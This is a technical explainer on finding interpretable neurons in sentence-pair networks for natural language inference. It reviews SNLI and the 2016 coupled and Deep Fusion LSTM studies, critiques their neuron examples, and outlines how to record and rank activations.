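# Finding interpretable neurons in sentence-pair networks from the word pairs that activate them most

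## Sentence-pair networks and their neurons

A sentence-pair network is a neural network that takes two sentences and outputs a label or score for how they relate. The output may indicate whether the first sentence implies the second, whether the two mean the same thing, or whether one answers the other. The network also computes many intermediate numbers whose meanings nobody specified in advance. Some of these numbers follow a pattern that a person can name. For example, one may be high whenever the two sentences mention different colours and low otherwise. Researchers look for these patterns by running many sentence pairs through the network and listing the pairs of words or phrases, one from each sentence, for which a given number is highest.

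### The tasks and the SNLI corpus

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a premise entails a hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, explained the labels to their annotators with the premise "Two dogs are running through a field". One hypothesis for each label:

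- entailment (definitely true): "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral (might be true): "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction (definitely false): "The pets are sitting on a couch."

Word pairs often indicate how two sentences are related. "Dogs" and "animals", or "field" and "outdoors", suggest that the hypothesis follows from the premise, while "run" and "sit" suggest a contradiction. Bowman and colleagues also trained a simple classifier without a neural network. Its features included every pairing of a premise word with a hypothesis word of the same part of speech, similar pairings of two-word phrases, and some simpler measures such as word overlap. It labelled 78.2 per cent of the test sentence pairs correctly, against 77.6 per cent for their best neural network. But matching words is not enough. All their systems failed when the premise was "A woman prepares ingredients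 for a bowl of soup" and the hypothesis was "A soup bowl prepares a woman".

In paraphrase detection, a network decides only whether two sentences mean the same thing, as "How can I learn to swim?" and "What is the best way to learn swimming?" roughly do. In question-answer matching, it usually outputs a score, because it has to rank several candidate answers. For this task, Liu, Qiu and Huang (2016), in *Modelling Interaction of Sentence Pair with Coupled-LSTMs*, gave their network each question once with a right answer and once with a wrong one. The training penalty is zero only when the right answer scores at least one point higher than the wrong one.

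Most studies of neurons in sentence-pair networks use the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues built. About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, received photo captions without the photos and wrote one hypothesis for each label. The corpus contains 570,152 sentence pairs, with 550,152 for training, 10,000 for development and 10,000 for testing. Premises average 14.1 tokens (words and punctuation marks) and hypotheses 8.3. For about a tenth of the pairs, four more annotators chose a label. At least three of the five people agreed on 98 per cent of these pairs, but all five agreed on only 58 per cent, so some labels are matters of judgement.

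In SNLI both sentences are supposed to describe the same scene, so a clash between two words (two oceans, two colours) often determines the label. For example, "A boat sank in the Pacific Ocean" and "A boat sank in the Atlantic Ocean" contradict each other if they are about one boat, but are compatible if they are about two. A neuron that responds to clashing words is therefore useful to a network on this corpus, but might be much less useful on sentences from unrelated documents. The workers' wording habits can also reveal a label without any comparison of the sentences.

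SNLI is still in use. *Lost in Inference* (2024), a study of NLI as a test for large language models, uses SNLI's 10,000 development pairs as one of its benchmarks. It also uses MNLI, a later corpus whose premises come from nine sources.

### Layers, neurons and activations

A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a vector (a list of numbers), multiplies it by weights, and usually passes the result through a fixed function such as tanh, which squeezes every number into the range from −1 to 1. The resulting vector goes to the next layer. Training adjusts the weights to make the final output match the correct labels as often as possible.

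A neuron, or unit, is one coordinate of the output vector of a hidden layer, which is a layer between the input and the final output. Its activation is the value of that coordinate for a given input. A neuron has one activation if its layer produces a single vector for the whole input, or one per position if the layer produces a vector at every position, such as every word.

### How a recurrent network carries information

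A recurrent network takes in a sentence one word at a time. At each word it computes a new hidden state, which is a vector, from the vector for the current word and the hidden state left over from the previous word:

$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(x_t, h_{t-1})$

Here $x_t$ is the vector for word number $t$ and $h_t$ is the hidden state after that word. The weights are the same at every step. The hidden state after the fifth word can depend on all five words, so a neuron's activation at the word "couch" may depend as much on an earlier word as on "couch".

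In a simple recurrent network, information from early words tends to fade, and training has difficulty in linking distant words. The long short-term memory network (LSTM) reduces this problem by keeping a separate memory next to the hidden state. Three gates, each a number between 0 and 1 for every memory coordinate, control it. For one coordinate:

$c_t = f \cdot c_{t-1} + i \cdot g$

$h_t = o \cdot \tanh(c_t)$

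The forget gate $f$ sets how much of the old memory $c_{t-1}$ stays. The input gate $i$ sets how much of the new candidate value $g$ enters the memory. The output gate $o$ sets how much of the memory passes into the hidden state.

For example, suppose one memory coordinate holds 0.8. If the forget gate is 1 and the input gate is 0, the coordinate still holds 0.8 after the next word, and after the next fifty words if the gates stay at those values. If both gates are 0, the coordinate becomes 0 at the next word.

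### What max pooling keeps

Sentences vary in length, but the last layers of a network usually need an input of fixed size. Max pooling solves this by keeping only each neuron's largest value over a region of positions. If a neuron has the activations 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 at three words, max pooling over those words keeps 0.7 and discards the other two values, along with the position of the 0.7.

The loss can reduce accuracy. In *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* (2014), a network with ordinary max pooling classified film reviews less accurately than one that merely adds up word vectors (77.1 against 80.5 per cent). The likely explanation, according to the paper, is that pooling discarded most of the words that carry sentiment.

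Max pooling helps with interpreting neurons. The network that Liu and colleagues used for SNLI pools over all positions, so the later layers receive only each neuron's highest activation. A list of the inputs that activate a neuron most is therefore close to a list of what the rest of the network receives from it.

### Four designs, by where the sentences meet

Liu and colleagues group the models of their time by the stage at which the two sentences first interact. The three groups use separate encoders, attention and grids. Transformers are a fourth, later design.

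A separate-encoder network turns each sentence into a vector separately, then compares the two vectors. In Bowman and colleagues' version, two identical copies of an LSTM reduce the sentences to 100 numbers each, and three layers of 200 neurons process the two vectors together. Bowman and colleagues wanted to test how much meaning a sentence vector can hold, and accepted that this design prevents the network from directly comparing words across the two sentences.

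With attention, the network uses one sentence while encoding the other. In the word-by-word form, it computes a weight for every premise word at each hypothesis word, then uses those weights to take a weighted average of the premise's hidden vectors. Each word pair therefore has a number, but that number is an attention weight, not the output of a neuron.

A grid network computes a hidden vector for every pair of word positions. In the coupled LSTMs of Liu and colleagues, the vector at cell $(i, j)$ depends on word $i$ of the first sentence, word $j$ of the second, and the vectors at the neighbouring cells $(i-1, j)$ and $(i, j-1)$. A neuron's activations over all the cells form its activation grid. For a premise of 14 words and a hypothesis of 8, the grid has 112 cells, and a layer of 50 neurons yields 50 such grids. A cell's value also reflects earlier words in both sentences, so a high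 activation at "running" and "sitting" is good evidence, but not proof, that the neuron responds to those two words.

A cross-encoder is a transformer that takes both sentences as one sequence, with a marker between them. Its attention layers let each position draw on every other position, in either sentence, rather than passing a memory from word to word. Its feed-forward layers then process each position separately. According to *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (Vijayakumar, 2023), feed-forward layers hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, yet researchers have studied them much less than attention layers. A feed-forward neuron has an activation at each token (a word or piece of a word). That activation can depend on words in the other sentence, but it doesn't show which ones.

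Only the grid network gives a neuron an activation for each word pair:

| Design | Where the sentences meet | What a neuron has an activation for |
|---|---|---|
| Separate encoders | After each sentence has become one vector | Each word of one sentence, or the sentence pair as a whole |
| Attention | While the network encodes one of the sentences | Each word of the sentence it is encoding |
| Grid network | At every pair of words | Each word pair |
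| Cross-encoder | In the attention layers | Each token of the joined sequence |

Networks in which the two sentences interact earlier were more accurate on SNLI. Liu and colleagues list 77.6 per cent accuracy for separate LSTMs and 83.5 per cent for word-by-word attention. Their own best grid network reached 85.1 per cent with fewer parameters than either.

In practice, transformers have replaced all the recurrent designs, and Vijayakumar describes transformers as the state of the art in language processing since 2017. In *Revisiting Karpathy’s 'The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Recurrent Neural Networks'*, a more recent source but only a personal blog post, Thomas (2025) files recurrent networks under "Retro Language Models" and studies them to learn what people did before transformers. Grid networks are still the easiest place to learn the method, because every activation already belongs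 to two particular words.

### Why researchers look at the strongest inputs

Neurons are unlabeled, and their weights are hard to interpret on their own, but a researcher can easily observe a neuron's activation on any number of inputs. Sorting those inputs by activation and reading the top of the list is a simple way to get a first guess about what the neuron responds to.

The practice of looking at the inputs that activate a unit most comes from image recognition. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (2013) treats a single unit as if it were an object detector. It computes the unit's activation on about 10 million image regions, sorts them from highest to lowest, removes overlapping regions and displays the top ones. For some units, these regions showed people or printed text. For one, they showed both dog faces and arrays of dots, an early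 example of a polysemantic neuron, which responds to several unrelated things. Looking at a unit's top nine images later became common practice, according to the survey *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization* (2019), which cautions that all nine may show only one of the several features a unit responds to. The activation grid also has a counterpart in vision. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), each unit has an activation at every position in the image.

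Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) raised an early objection to interpreting neurons by their top inputs. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they collected the images that most activate a single neuron, and then the images that maximise a random weighted mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The images for the mixtures looked as coherent as those for single neurons. A coherent list of top inputs is therefore weak evidence that a neuron is special, since an arbitrary mixture may yield one too.

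Researchers applied the ranking to text soon afterwards. *A Convolutional Neural Network for Modelling Sentences* examines 288 neurons in a network for film reviews, each of which covers seven words at a time. For each neuron, it sorts all the seven-word sequences in the validation and test data by how strongly they activate the neuron. It reports neurons for praise and complaint, as well as one for "not" and one for "too".

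For recurrent networks, the best-known early examples come from *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* (Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei, 2015). Karpathy and colleagues trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the Linux kernel source code, then coloured the text by the value of one coordinate of the network's memory, called a cell. One cell learned to switch on inside quotation marks and off outside them, which is useful for predicting the closing mark. The error signal reached back only 100 characters during training, yet the cell kept track of a quotation of about 230. Karpathy and colleagues suppose that it developed on shorter quotations and then generalised to longer ones. The cells they display are selected examples and do not show how common such behaviour is.

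Independently, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, drew the 60 numbers in a phrase's vector as coloured bars. Adding "a lot" or "so much" strengthened a few of the bars, and negation reversed some, though less clearly. Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues (2016), in *LSTMVis*, built an interactive tool in which the user selects a phrase and a threshold. The tool finds the neurons above the threshold over that phrase, then searches a large dataset for other passages with a similar pattern. They designed it partly because earlier work had found some interpretable patterns but also much noise.

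The closest forerunner of the method for sentence pairs is the "top K contexts" technique in *Representation of linguistic form and function in recurrent neural networks* (2016). It records every neuron's activation at every word of a corpus and lists the phrases with the highest activations for each neuron. The paper states that this assumes high activation indicates importance. In a network trained on image captions, one neuron's activation was modest at "broccoli", dropped over the next two words, and peaked at "potatoes". Its top 20 five-word phrases all contained more than one food. This neuron appears to respond to a combination of words within one sentence. In a grid network, the two words can come from different sentences, and the activation grid has a cell for each such pair.

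## The 2016 case studies

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai looked for interpretable neurons in grid networks in two 2016 papers. Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2016) presented *Deep Fusion LSTMs for Text Semantic Matching* in Berlin in August. The same four researchers and a fifth presented the coupled LSTMs in Austin in November. Each paper mainly proposes a new network and compares its accuracy with that of others, and has one short subsection on neurons. The coupled LSTMs are the better place to start because their paper specifies how a neuron's activations reach the classifier.

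### The tightly coupled cell

A cell in a grid builds on two previous states, one for each sentence, whereas an ordinary LSTM builds on only one. Liu and colleagues tried two ways of combining them. In the loosely coupled version, every cell holds two hidden vectors and two memories, from one LSTM that moves along the first sentence and another that moves along the second. Each LSTM takes the other's hidden vectors as input but keeps its own memory. In the tightly coupled version, every cell has one hidden vector and one memory. Liu and colleagues examined neurons only in the tightly coupled version.

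A tightly coupled cell at position $(i, j)$ takes in four vectors: word $x_i$ of the first sentence, word $y_j$ of the second, and the hidden vectors $h_{i,j-1}$ and $h_{i-1,j}$ of two neighbouring cells. It multiplies them by one weight matrix to compute a candidate value $g$, an input gate $s$, an output gate $o$ and two forget gates, $f^1$ and $f^2$. The new memory and hidden vector are:

$c_{i,j} = s \cdot g + f^1 \cdot c_{i,j-1} + f^2 \cdot c_{i-1,j}$

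$h_{i,j} = o \cdot \tanh(c_{i,j})$

The only structural change from an ordinary LSTM is the second forget gate, which lets the cell keep or drop each neighbour's memory separately.

For example, if a coordinate has a candidate of 0.9, an input gate of 1, both forget gates at 0.5, and neighbouring memories of 0.4 and 0.2, its new memory is 0.9 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.2. With an output gate of 0.5, its activation is 0.5 × tanh(1.2), or about 0.42. If the input gate were 0, the two words at this cell would add nothing to the memory, but the activation would still be about 0.15 because the neighbours' memories remain. A cell can therefore be active because of words elsewhere in the sentences.

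### Four reading directions and their sum

A single pass through the grid starts at one corner, so each cell reflects only the words up to $x_i$ and $y_j$. Liu and colleagues run four passes, one from each corner:

| Pass | Neighbours it draws on | Words it has read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $(i-1, j)$ and $(i, j-1)$ | Up to $x_i$, up to $y_j$ |
| 2 | $(i-1, j)$ and $(i, j+1)$ | Up to $x_i$, from $y_j$ onwards |
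| 3 | $(i+1, j)$ and $(i, j+1)$ | From $x_i$ onwards, from $y_j$ onwards |
| 4 | $(i+1, j)$ and $(i, j-1)$ | From $x_i$ onwards, up to $y_j$ |

An aggregation layer then adds the four hidden vectors at each cell:

$\hat{h}_{i,j} = h^1_{i,j} + h^2_{i,j} + h^3_{i,j} + h^4_{i,j}$

The neurons that Liu and colleagues inspected are coordinates of this sum. Each of the four terms lies between −1 and 1, so a neuron's activation lies between −4 and 4. Together the four passes cover both sentences, so the activation can depend on every word in them. The activation alone does not show how much each pass contributed. A value of 0.6 could come from one pass producing 0.6 and the others 0, or from each producing 0.15.

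The network reportedly has 77,500 parameters with either one pass or four, so the passes apparently share their weights. In that case, coordinate 17 applies the same calculation to four different contexts. Adding the passes would make little sense if the coordinate had an unrelated role in each.

Four passes and their aggregation layer form one block. The network can stack several blocks, with the output of one block serving as the input to the next.

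### What the classifier receives

For a premise of $n$ words and a hypothesis of $m$ words, the last block outputs $n \times m$ cells with $d$ activations each. The pooling layer divides each neuron's activation grid into $p \times q$ regions of roughly equal size and keeps the largest activation in each region. The settings for SNLI were 50 neurons and $p = q = 1$, so the whole grid is a single region. For neuron $k$, only one number remains:

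$m_k = \max_{i,j} \hat{h}_{i,j,k}$

A fully connected layer takes these 50 numbers, and a final step turns its output into probabilities for entailment, neutral and contradiction. A premise of 12 tokens and a hypothesis of 8 produce 96 cells and 4,800 activations, but the classifier receives only 50 of them. For matching questions with answers, Liu and colleagues used $p = 2$ and $q = 1$, so the later layers receive two numbers per neuron, one for each half of the first sentence.

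The reported parameter counts fit this account. A cell's weight matrix has 300 inputs (two word vectors of 100 numbers and two hidden vectors of 50) and 250 outputs (five sets of 50), which makes 75,000 weights. The remaining 2,500 of the reported 77,500 match a fully connected layer with 50 inputs and 50 outputs. The count evidently leaves out biases and the small output layer. In the network with four blocks, each upper block can take 50 numbers from the block below in place of the two word vectors, which reduces its weights to 37,500. Three upper blocks bring the total to the reported 190,000.

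With these settings, a researcher looks up a neuron's maximum over the grid, and the classifier uses the same value. Liu and colleagues made this connection in a preprint, where they described pooling as keeping "the most informative interactions captured by the neuron". The conference version omits that sentence.

Every neuron has a maximum for every sentence pair, so the classifier still receives a number, though a low one, when nothing in the sentences fits the neuron's usual pattern. Strongly negative activations almost never reach the classifier, because a single higher value anywhere in the grid displaces them. Which label the classifier favours also depends on the weights in the later layers, which the paper does not examine.

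### Accuracy

Liu and colleagues reached 85.1 per cent on the SNLI test set with a network of four stacked blocks. A single block reached 81.6 per cent, or 80.1 per cent with only one reading direction. Stacking helped the competing attention network much less. A stacked version that Liu and colleagues trained with the same settings reached only 83.7 per cent.

These figures are now out of date, and 85.1 per cent was not the record even then. Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, a web page that collects published results, lists a 2015 network at 86.1 per cent, though with ten times as many parameters. The highest result on the list is 93.1 per cent, from 2021. The accuracy still matters for interpretation because it shows that the network did the task reasonably well, so at least some of its 50 numbers must carry useful information about the label.

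### Four neurons in the coupled LSTMs

Liu and colleagues ran a trained tightly coupled network on the test set, drew heat maps of individual activation grids from the last aggregation layer, and looked at where the maximum fell. They don't specify whether this was the four-block network, although "last" suggests that it had more than one block. They conclude that "some cells are bound to certain roles".

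The first heat map shows the neuron's activation for the premise "A person in a red shirt and black pants hunched over" and the hypothesis "A person is wearing a green shirt", a pair whose correct label is contradiction. The activation is much higher in the patch that includes the cell for "red" and "green" than elsewhere. Liu and colleagues conclude that the neuron monitors interactions about colour.

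Liu and colleagues also draw a stronger conclusion from the same picture. The premise contains a second colour word, "black", and (black, green) is a pair of different colours, just like (red, green). But "black" describes the trousers, so it has no bearing on whether the shirt is green. They report that the model ignores "black", and take this as a sign of "contextual understanding, not just word level interaction".

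That is possible, but one sentence pair can't establish it. The neuron may respond more to "red" than to "black", whatever the garment. Swapping the two colours in the premise would distinguish between these explanations, but the paper doesn't include that test.

In the second heat map, the sentences are "A woman wearing jeans is walking down the street" and "A person is outside". A different neuron is most active around "walking down the street" and "outside". Liu and colleagues add that the pooling layer can easily capture such patterns, as it can any pattern that produces the highest activation in the grid.

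A table then lists four neurons with three word or phrase pairs each:

- Neuron 3: (in a pool, swimming), (near a fountain, next to the ocean) and (street, outside).
- Neuron 9: (doing a skateboard, skateboarding), (sidewalk with, inside) and (standing, seated).
- Neuron 17: (blue jacket, blue jacket), (wearing black, wearing white) and (green uniform, red uniform).
- Neuron 25: (a man, two other men), (a man, two girls) and (an old woman, two people).

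Neurons 17 and 25 are easy to name because one concerns colours and the other the number of people. The pairs for neuron 3 all concern places, but they don't share a logical relation. Somebody on a street is normally outside, whereas being near a fountain doesn't suggest being next to the ocean. Neuron 9 is even harder to name, because its first pair is nearly a repetition, the middle one contrasts two locations, and the last describes conflicting postures. It could be polysemantic, or its pairs could share a factor that three examples are too few to reveal. Liu and colleagues call all four neurons interpretable, but this table contains no explanations.

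The pairs for neuron 17 also make the first heat map ambiguous. The high activation at (red, green) could signal a contradiction, but the neuron's list also includes (blue jacket, blue jacket), and identical jackets suggest agreement. If the neuron is about equally active in both cases, it indicates that both sentences mention colours, and other neurons must indicate whether the colours match. If it is more active when the colours differ, it could signal a contradiction by itself. The table has no activation values, so either is possible.

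SNLI offers an easy first check of whether the neuron responds to a clash or merely to colour words. In a copy of the corpus on Hugging Face that includes written explanations of the labels, the premise about the red shirt appears with three hypotheses. One is the contradiction about the green shirt (worded "The person" instead of "A person"). Another is "A person wears a red shirt", which the premise entails. The check would compare the neuron's maximum on these two, but the paper shows only the contradiction.

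The numbering is inconsistent as well. The colour heat map is captioned as the 3rd neuron and the street heat map as the 17th, but in the table neuron 3 has (street, outside) and neuron 17 has the colours. Most likely, somebody swapped the two captions. The figure and table could also come from separately trained networks, whose neuron numbers wouldn't correspond because training gives no coordinate a fixed role. The examples themselves are unaffected, but a reader can't be certain that the heat map and the table show the same neuron. This affects the argument about "black". The table includes (wearing black, wearing white), so if the neuron is the same one as in the heat map, it does respond to "black" in some contexts, which would make the contextual reading a little more plausible.

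### How Deep Fusion LSTMs differ

The Deep Fusion network also computes a vector for every pair of word positions, but it keeps two LSTMs apart, as the loosely coupled version does. One follows the first sentence and the other follows the second:

$(h^x_{i,j}, c^x_{i,j}) = \mathrm{LSTM}(H_{i,j}, c^x_{i-1,j}, x_i)$

$(h^y_{i,j}, c^y_{i,j}) = \mathrm{LSTM}(H_{i,j}, c^y_{i,j-1}, y_j)$

The cell's vector is the two hidden vectors joined end to end. Both LSTMs receive the same history $H_{i,j}$, so each influences the other.

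In the simplest case, $H_{i,j}$ would consist of the hidden vectors from the two neighbouring cells. Liu and colleagues were concerned that an LSTM's memory is too small to hold all the interactions between two sentences, so they stored the last nine hidden vectors along each sentence. The network computes an attention weight for each stored vector and takes the weighted average:

$r^x_{i,j} = \sum_{k=1}^{9} a_k \, h^x_{i-k,j}$

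It does the same along the second sentence to obtain $r^y_{i,j}$, and the two averages together form $H_{i,j}$. The weights $a_k$ depend on the stored vector, the current word and the previous average. Liu and colleagues tried 1, 3, 6, 9 and 12, and chose 9.

The average SNLI hypothesis is shorter than nine steps, so a cell at the end of a typical hypothesis can draw directly on all the earlier hypothesis positions. An activation at one word pair therefore has even more possible causes than in the coupled LSTMs, at least among the words already read. In one example, when the network processes "competition" in both sentences, the highest attention weights fall on "warm" and "before" in one sentence and on "gymnast", "ready" and "for" in the other.

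With a hidden layer size of 100, the Deep Fusion network reached 84.6 per cent on the SNLI test set. The Stanford NLP Group lists it with 320,000 parameters, considerably more than the stacked coupled LSTMs that slightly outperformed it.

The most important difference for interpretation is that the paper describes no pooling at the output. The classifier uses what Liu and colleagues call the matching vector, which represents the interaction of the two complete sentences. By their definitions, the vector that covers both complete sentences is the one at the last cell of the grid. If the classifier receives that vector, a peak in the middle of the grid affects the answer only as far as the LSTMs carry it to the last cell. The maximum over the grid would still be informative about the neuron, but the classifier would no longer use it.

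In the part on neurons, Liu and colleagues write that they examined "the last aggregation layer" of the Deep Fusion network, but they define no such layer for it. The phrase matches the coupled-LSTM paper, whose network does have that layer. Perhaps the Deep Fusion network had aggregation and pooling layers that the description omits. The published description is not enough to rebuild the inspected layer with certainty.

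### Five neurons in the Deep Fusion LSTMs

Liu and colleagues follow the same steps of running the network on the test set, drawing heat maps, and looking at the maximum activations. The first heat map is for the sentences "Dog running with pet toy being by another dog" and "A dog is being chased by a cat", which are labeled as a contradiction. Neuron 5 is far more active in the patch containing "cat" and "dog" than elsewhere. They describe the neuron as responding to different things of the same type.

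The first sentence contains "dog" twice, and Liu and colleagues report that the model ignores the useless one. This is better evidence for an effect of context than the example with "black". Both cells pair "dog" with "cat", so a difference in activation must come from the words' surroundings or position, provided that the network treats "Dog" and "dog" as the same word. But position alone might explain it. Liu and colleagues don't specify which "dog" they mean. If the active one is the second, it and "cat" are the last words of their sentences, and a neuron could be more active at that cell simply because its memory has built up as the network read both sentences.

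The second heat map pairs "A young family enjoys feeling ocean waves lap at their feet" with "A family is at the beach". Neuron 11 is most active around "ocean waves" and "beach". These phrases share no words, so word overlap can't explain the activation.

Unlike the coupled-LSTM paper, this one gives an explanation for every neuron in its table, and the numbers in the table agree with those of the heat maps:

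| Neuron | Explanation by Liu and colleagues | Word or phrase pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | "different entities or events of the same type" | (jeans, shirt), (dog, cat), (retriever, cat), (stand, sitting) |
| 11 | "word pair related to lexical entailment" | (pool, swimming), (street, outside), (animal, dog), (grass, outside) |
| 20 | "words with different morphology" | (skateboard, skateboarding), (running, runs), (advertisement, ad), (grassy, grass) |
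| 49 | "words related to color" | (blue, blue), (wearing black, wearing white), (green uniform, red uniform) |
| 55 | "subjects with singular or plural forms" | (a man, two other men), (a man, two girls), (Two women, No one) |

The explanations fit most of the pairs, but some pairs fit only loosely. (Two women, No one) is more about how many people there are than about grammatical number. In (animal, dog), "dog" entails "animal" but not the reverse, and the table doesn't show which word comes from the premise. Pairs that fit the explanation for neuron 5, "different things of the same type", aren't always contradictions, which matters for the task. A person can't stand and sit at once, as in (stand, sitting), but can wear jeans and a shirt at once, as in (jeans, shirt).

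Each explanation is also only one of several that fit the word pairs. Neuron 20 might respond to words with the same stem or to words with a similar meaning, since all four of its pairs fit both descriptions. Liu and colleagues did not test their explanations on further sentence pairs.

### The overlap between the two tables

The coupled-LSTM table has twelve pairs. Five of them appear in exactly the same form in the Deep Fusion table:

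- (street, outside)
- (wearing black, wearing white)
- (green uniform, red uniform)
- (a man, two other men)
- (a man, two girls)

Some others are close, such as (in a pool, swimming) and (pool, swimming). Both tables also group the pairs in the same way, with the two clashing colour pairs under one neuron and the two pairs with "a man" under another.

The overlap between the tables would be notable if each came from an independent search, because it would mean that two networks with different equations had learned neurons with similar roles, strongly activated by the same test phrases. This could have happened, since both networks trained on the same corpus and were tested on the same sentences. But the researchers may also have looked for similar neurons the second time, or picked familiar examples out of longer lists. Neither paper comments on the overlap or reports how the pairs ranked,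 so it would be wrong to count the two tables as independent confirmations of each other.

### How much the examples can support

The tables cover 4 of 50 neurons in the coupled LSTMs and 5 of 100 in the Deep Fusion LSTMs (or 5 of 200, if the hidden vectors of both LSTMs count). Neither paper gives a rule for choosing these neurons. It isn't clear whether the researchers looked at all the neurons and found only a few they could interpret, or stopped once they had enough for a table.

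The missing count matters because interpretable neurons may be rare. *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, from the year before, also displayed selected cells, but it plotted how often each gate in the whole network was nearly open or nearly closed as well. The Fudan papers contain no comparable statistic for their neurons. *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (2019) noted in its summary of earlier research on recurrent networks that most units have no clear interpretation. It also cited evidence that interpretable units are no more important to a network's performance than others.

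It is equally unclear how the word pairs were chosen. Liu and colleagues describe the entries in both tables as "representative" pairs that can activate the neurons, which is a weaker claim than calling them the highest-ranking ones. They also do not explain how a cell, which belongs to two single words, becomes a pair of phrases such as (near a fountain, next to the ocean). Somebody must have decided where each phrase begins and ends, and that decision can make a pattern look tidier, although the entry (sidewalk with, inside) looks more like the output of a mechanical rule.

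The case studies also lack a baseline. Colours are very common in SNLI. Of 24 consecutive premises in the Hugging Face copy, 10 mention the colour of a garment. To judge whether a neuron is specific to colours, readers would need to know how often colour pairs occur among its mid-range activations, and what the lists of top word pairs look like for an untrained network or for random mixtures of neurons. Neither paper reports an ablation, so the effect of these neurons on the predicted labels is unknown.

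Both papers draw the same two conclusions in nearly the same words. The first is that "the model could capture some reasoning patterns", because activations tend to peak where parts of the two sentences are related in meaning. The examples support a modest version of this claim. In the sentence pairs shown, some neurons are most active at words whose relation is relevant to the label, and in the coupled LSTMs the classifier's input consists of those peaks, so the neurons could plausibly contribute to a judgement. "Reasoning" would also require evidence that the network combines them appropriately, for example by using a clash of colours only when both colours describe the same garment.

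The second conclusion is that the models capture "contextual interactions beyond word level". The phrase pairs in the tables don't establish this, since a neuron that responds only to "blue" would also be highly active for (blue jacket, blue jacket). The observations about an ignored word are more relevant, but each paper has only one, and both have simpler possible explanations.

Both papers also discuss mistakes, and it would have been useful to look at neurons in these cases. The coupled LSTMs failed to recognise that "A girl takes off her shoes and eats blue cotton candy" entails "The girl is eating while barefoot", which Liu and colleagues attribute to a failure to capture the key pattern. The Deep Fusion network misclassified the pair "A golden retriever nurses puppies" and "Puppies next to their mother", and they say this was because it did not connect "nurses" with "next to". They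 show no heat maps for either case. If some neuron was highly active at "takes off her shoes" and "barefoot", then the network had found the relevant phrases and the error arose later, in how the classifier used them.

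## Recording activations and finding the top pairs

The two Fudan papers describe their search in a few sentences, which leave many choices open for anyone who wants to repeat it. For a grid network, the steps are:

1. Choose a layer.
2. Run the network on sentence pairs that it did not train on.
3. Store each neuron's activation grid.
4. Rank the cells by activation.
5. Remove near-duplicates.
6. Draw heat maps of the grids near the top.
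7. Find out which words cause each peak, and write down the word or phrase pairs.

### The layer and the dataset

The natural layer to record is the one that feeds the pooling layer, because the classifier receives only its highest activations. In a lower block of a stacked network, every cell passes its activations to the block above, so a list of the highest activations leaves out much of what a neuron contributes.

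Strobelt and colleagues found an LSTM's memory easier to work with than its hidden states. The output gate can keep a stored value out of the hidden state for several words while the value remains visible in the memory. But pooling uses the hidden vectors, so a ranking of memory values would lose the connection with the classifier. The four reading directions are also worth storing separately, because they help to locate the cause of a high activation.

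If a researcher plans to test the descriptions later, it is better to search the SNLI development set than the test set, which Liu and colleagues used, because the test set then remains unseen. Bowman and colleagues kept each photo caption within one part of the corpus, so the premises in both sets are new to the network. The training set is 55 times as large and contains more examples of rare word pairs, but the network may have memorised some of those examples. The list can contain only word pairs that occur in the chosen set.

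### Storing the activation grids

An SNLI sentence pair of average length has about 117 cells, so the 10,000 pairs in the development set produce about 1.17 million activations per neuron, or 58.5 million for 50 neurons. At four bytes each, they take up about 234 megabytes, which is small enough to keep them all. The training set would need about 13 gigabytes, so it may be more practical to keep a running list of each neuron's highest activations and a histogram of the rest. Grids are larger in MNLI, where premises average 22.3 words and the longest has 401, according to *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (2017).

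Programs usually process several sentence pairs at once and pad the shorter sentences. The padded positions also produce activations, but these belong to no word, so the ranking should exclude them. It is important to check that the network's pooling layer excludes them too, because otherwise the classifier may receive a maximum that comes from padding and is missing from the ranking.

Full stops are harder to handle because they are real tokens with rows and columns in the grid. When a forward pass reaches the full stop, it has processed the whole sentence, so a high activation there could be due to any earlier word. Bowman and colleagues note that SNLI sentences often lack punctuation, so the presence of a full stop means little. But pooling includes full stops, so deleting their cells would hide values that the classifier receives. A reasonable compromise is to keep these cells, mark them,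 and report how many of a neuron's peaks fall on them.

Leaving out special tokens has a precedent. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) studied sparse autoencoders, networks that convert a layer's activations into a much longer list of numbers, called features, nearly all of which are zero. For one model, they discarded the activations at the marker that begins each text because they had learned that the autoencoders were trained without it.

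### One maximum per sentence pair, or all cells

The ranking can include every cell or only the highest cell of each sentence pair. Keeping only the highest cell matches max pooling and stops one sentence pair from filling the list, since the cells around a peak tend to be high too. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) similarly ranks each text for language models by its highest-activating token.

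Ranking all cells makes sense for finding several matches within one sentence pair, such as two garments that both change colour. If the network pools over several regions, taking the highest cell from each region is best.

Sentence pairs can also be ranked by a unit's average activation. *Discovery of Natural Language Concepts in Individual Units of CNNs* (Na, Choe et al., 2019) did this for networks that read single sentences, averaging each unit over all positions. In a grid network with max pooling, the average can be misleading. A sentence pair with an activation of 0.9 in one cell and 0 in the other 99 would rank below a pair with 0.05 in every cell, although the classifier receives 0.9 from the first and 0.05 from the second.

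Any such list covers very little of the neuron's behaviour. Twenty cells are about 0.002 per cent of 1.17 million, and twenty sentence pairs are 0.2 per cent of 10,000.

### Reading the very top or a wider sample

Reading the top 10 or 20 pairs is simple, and other researchers can repeat it exactly. Its main drawback is that the very top pairs may be unusual. Puri and colleagues introduced MaxAct*, a procedure for describing neurons and features in language models, which addresses this by storing the 1,000 texts with the highest activations and picking a few of them at random. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) used MaxAct* as a baseline and picked 15 texts.

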